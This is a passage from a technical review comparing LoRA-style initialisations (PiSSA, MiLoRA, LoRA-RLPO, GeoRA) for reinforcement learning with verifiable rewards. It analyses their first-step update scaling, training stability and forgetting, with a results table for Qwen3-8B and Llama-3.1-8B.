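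Their alternative, LoRA-RLPO, starts with $A_0 = V_r^\top$ and $B_0 = 0$. It uses the same leading directions as PiSSA on the input side, yet it trained stably and outperformed LoRA on mathematics. Starting in the leading directions is therefore not enough to cause the collapse.

The first training step shows an important difference. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the weights change as follows, to first order:

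$$\Delta W_{\text{RLPO}} = -\eta\, G V_rV_r^\top, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{PiSSA}} = -\eta\left(G V_r\Sigma_rV_r^\top + U_r\Sigma_rU_r^\top G\right).$$

LoRA-RLPO takes the step that full training would take, but only in the chosen input directions. PiSSA multiplies the step in each direction by that direction's singular value on both the input and output sides, so a direction with a singular value of 50 moves 50 times as far. With Adam, which evens out differences in gradient size, the factor would be closer to the square root, about 7.

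Zhang and colleagues attribute the instability to this scaling combined with the choice of directions. This explanation fits PiSSA better than MiLoRA. Multiplying by singular values below 1 makes the first steps smaller, so if MiLoRA's singular values are that small, amplification cannot explain its collapse. LoRA-RLPO also differs from PiSSA in starting with $B = 0$. Changing one feature at a time would show which difference matters.

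They also prove that starting with $B = 0$ and perpendicular unit rows in $A$ minimises the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in their analysis. Ordinary LoRA already comes close to this condition, because random rows in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With 16 rows of 1,536 entries, its first step multiplies different directions by factors of only about 0.8 to 1.2. The choice of directions doesn't seem crucial, since LoRA-RLMO, a version that starts with the smallest singular directions, also beat LoRA. The study measured training stability and mathematical accuracy, so it doesn't show whether either version reduces forgetting.

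### Avoiding large weights and leading directions

*The Path Not Taken* found that RLVR updates mostly avoid the leading directions, and Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) chose the starting directions in *GeoRA* to suit this pattern. They first made a masked copy of each weight matrix, keeping entries that were among the smallest 20% in either the original matrix or a low-rank approximation of it, and setting the rest to zero. They then used the leading singular directions of this copy as the starting values of $A$ and $B$, and froze the remainder of the original matrix.

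GeoRA only sets the starting point for $A$ and $B$, although the paper calls this a hard structural constraint. Training can then change $A$ and $B$ freely, so their product can become any matrix of the same rank, including one that alters the leading directions.

This study did measure forgetting, by training two models on mathematics with GRPO and then testing other abilities. In the table, "maths" is the average of four mathematics benchmarks. "Other" is the average of IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and TruthfulQA. "Change" is the change in the singular values relative to their norm.

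| Method | Qwen3-8B, maths | Qwen3-8B, other | Qwen3-8B, change | Llama-3.1-8B, maths | Llama-3.1-8B, other | Llama-3.1-8B, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 26.5 | 61.6 | – | 16.5 | 71.4 | – |
| All weights | 33.8 | 58.1 | – | 24.4 | 67.7 | – |
| LoRA | 31.4 | 59.5 | 23.5% | 21.7 | 69.8 | 21.4% |
| PiSSA | 32.3 | 57.3 | 41.8% | 23.4 | 67.3 | 39.5% |
| MiLoRA | 31.9 | 59.2 | 13.2% | 22.4 | 69.9 | 12.5% |
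| GeoRA | 34.0 | 61.3 | 9.6% | 24.5 | 70.2 | 9.2% |

GeoRA improved mathematics as much as full training did and reduced the other two abilities less. The paper also reports tests of coding, science and general knowledge, but on all three its scores for full training are identical to the untrained model's, for both Qwen and Llama. This is probably a copying error, so those tests cannot be used to compare GeoRA with full training.

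PiSSA learned more mathematics than LoRA here, so it does not always fail under RLVR. In another run, on Qwen3-4B with a high learning rate, it collapsed late in training. Zhang, Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse to PiSSA's overlap with the leading directions, but LoRA-RLPO's stability is evidence that overlap alone does not explain it. GeoRA also scales its starting matrices by singular values, but the masked copy's singular values are probably smaller, which would make GeoRA's first steps smaller.

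An ablation on Qwen3-4B suggests the choice of directions has a modest effect on accuracy. GeoRA averaged 25.4% on the four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.6% when it started from random directions and 23.4% when it started from the smallest ones. The ablation did not measure forgetting.

The changes in singular values are surprisingly large. Even GeoRA's 9% is hundreds of times the roughly 0.01% that Zhu and colleagues measured after long RLVR runs that updated all weights. Singular values cannot change by more than the weights do, so GeoRA must have moved the weights by at least 9% of their norm, and PiSSA by about 40%. If the measurements are correct, RLVR keeps singular values nearly fixed only when the training method and learning rate keep the update small.

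Among the four low-rank methods, those that changed the singular values less generally kept more of the other abilities. Preserving singular values may protect a model, but a smaller weight change would also tend to reduce both the change in singular values and the forgetting. The study did not compare forgetting at equal weight change or equal KL divergence.
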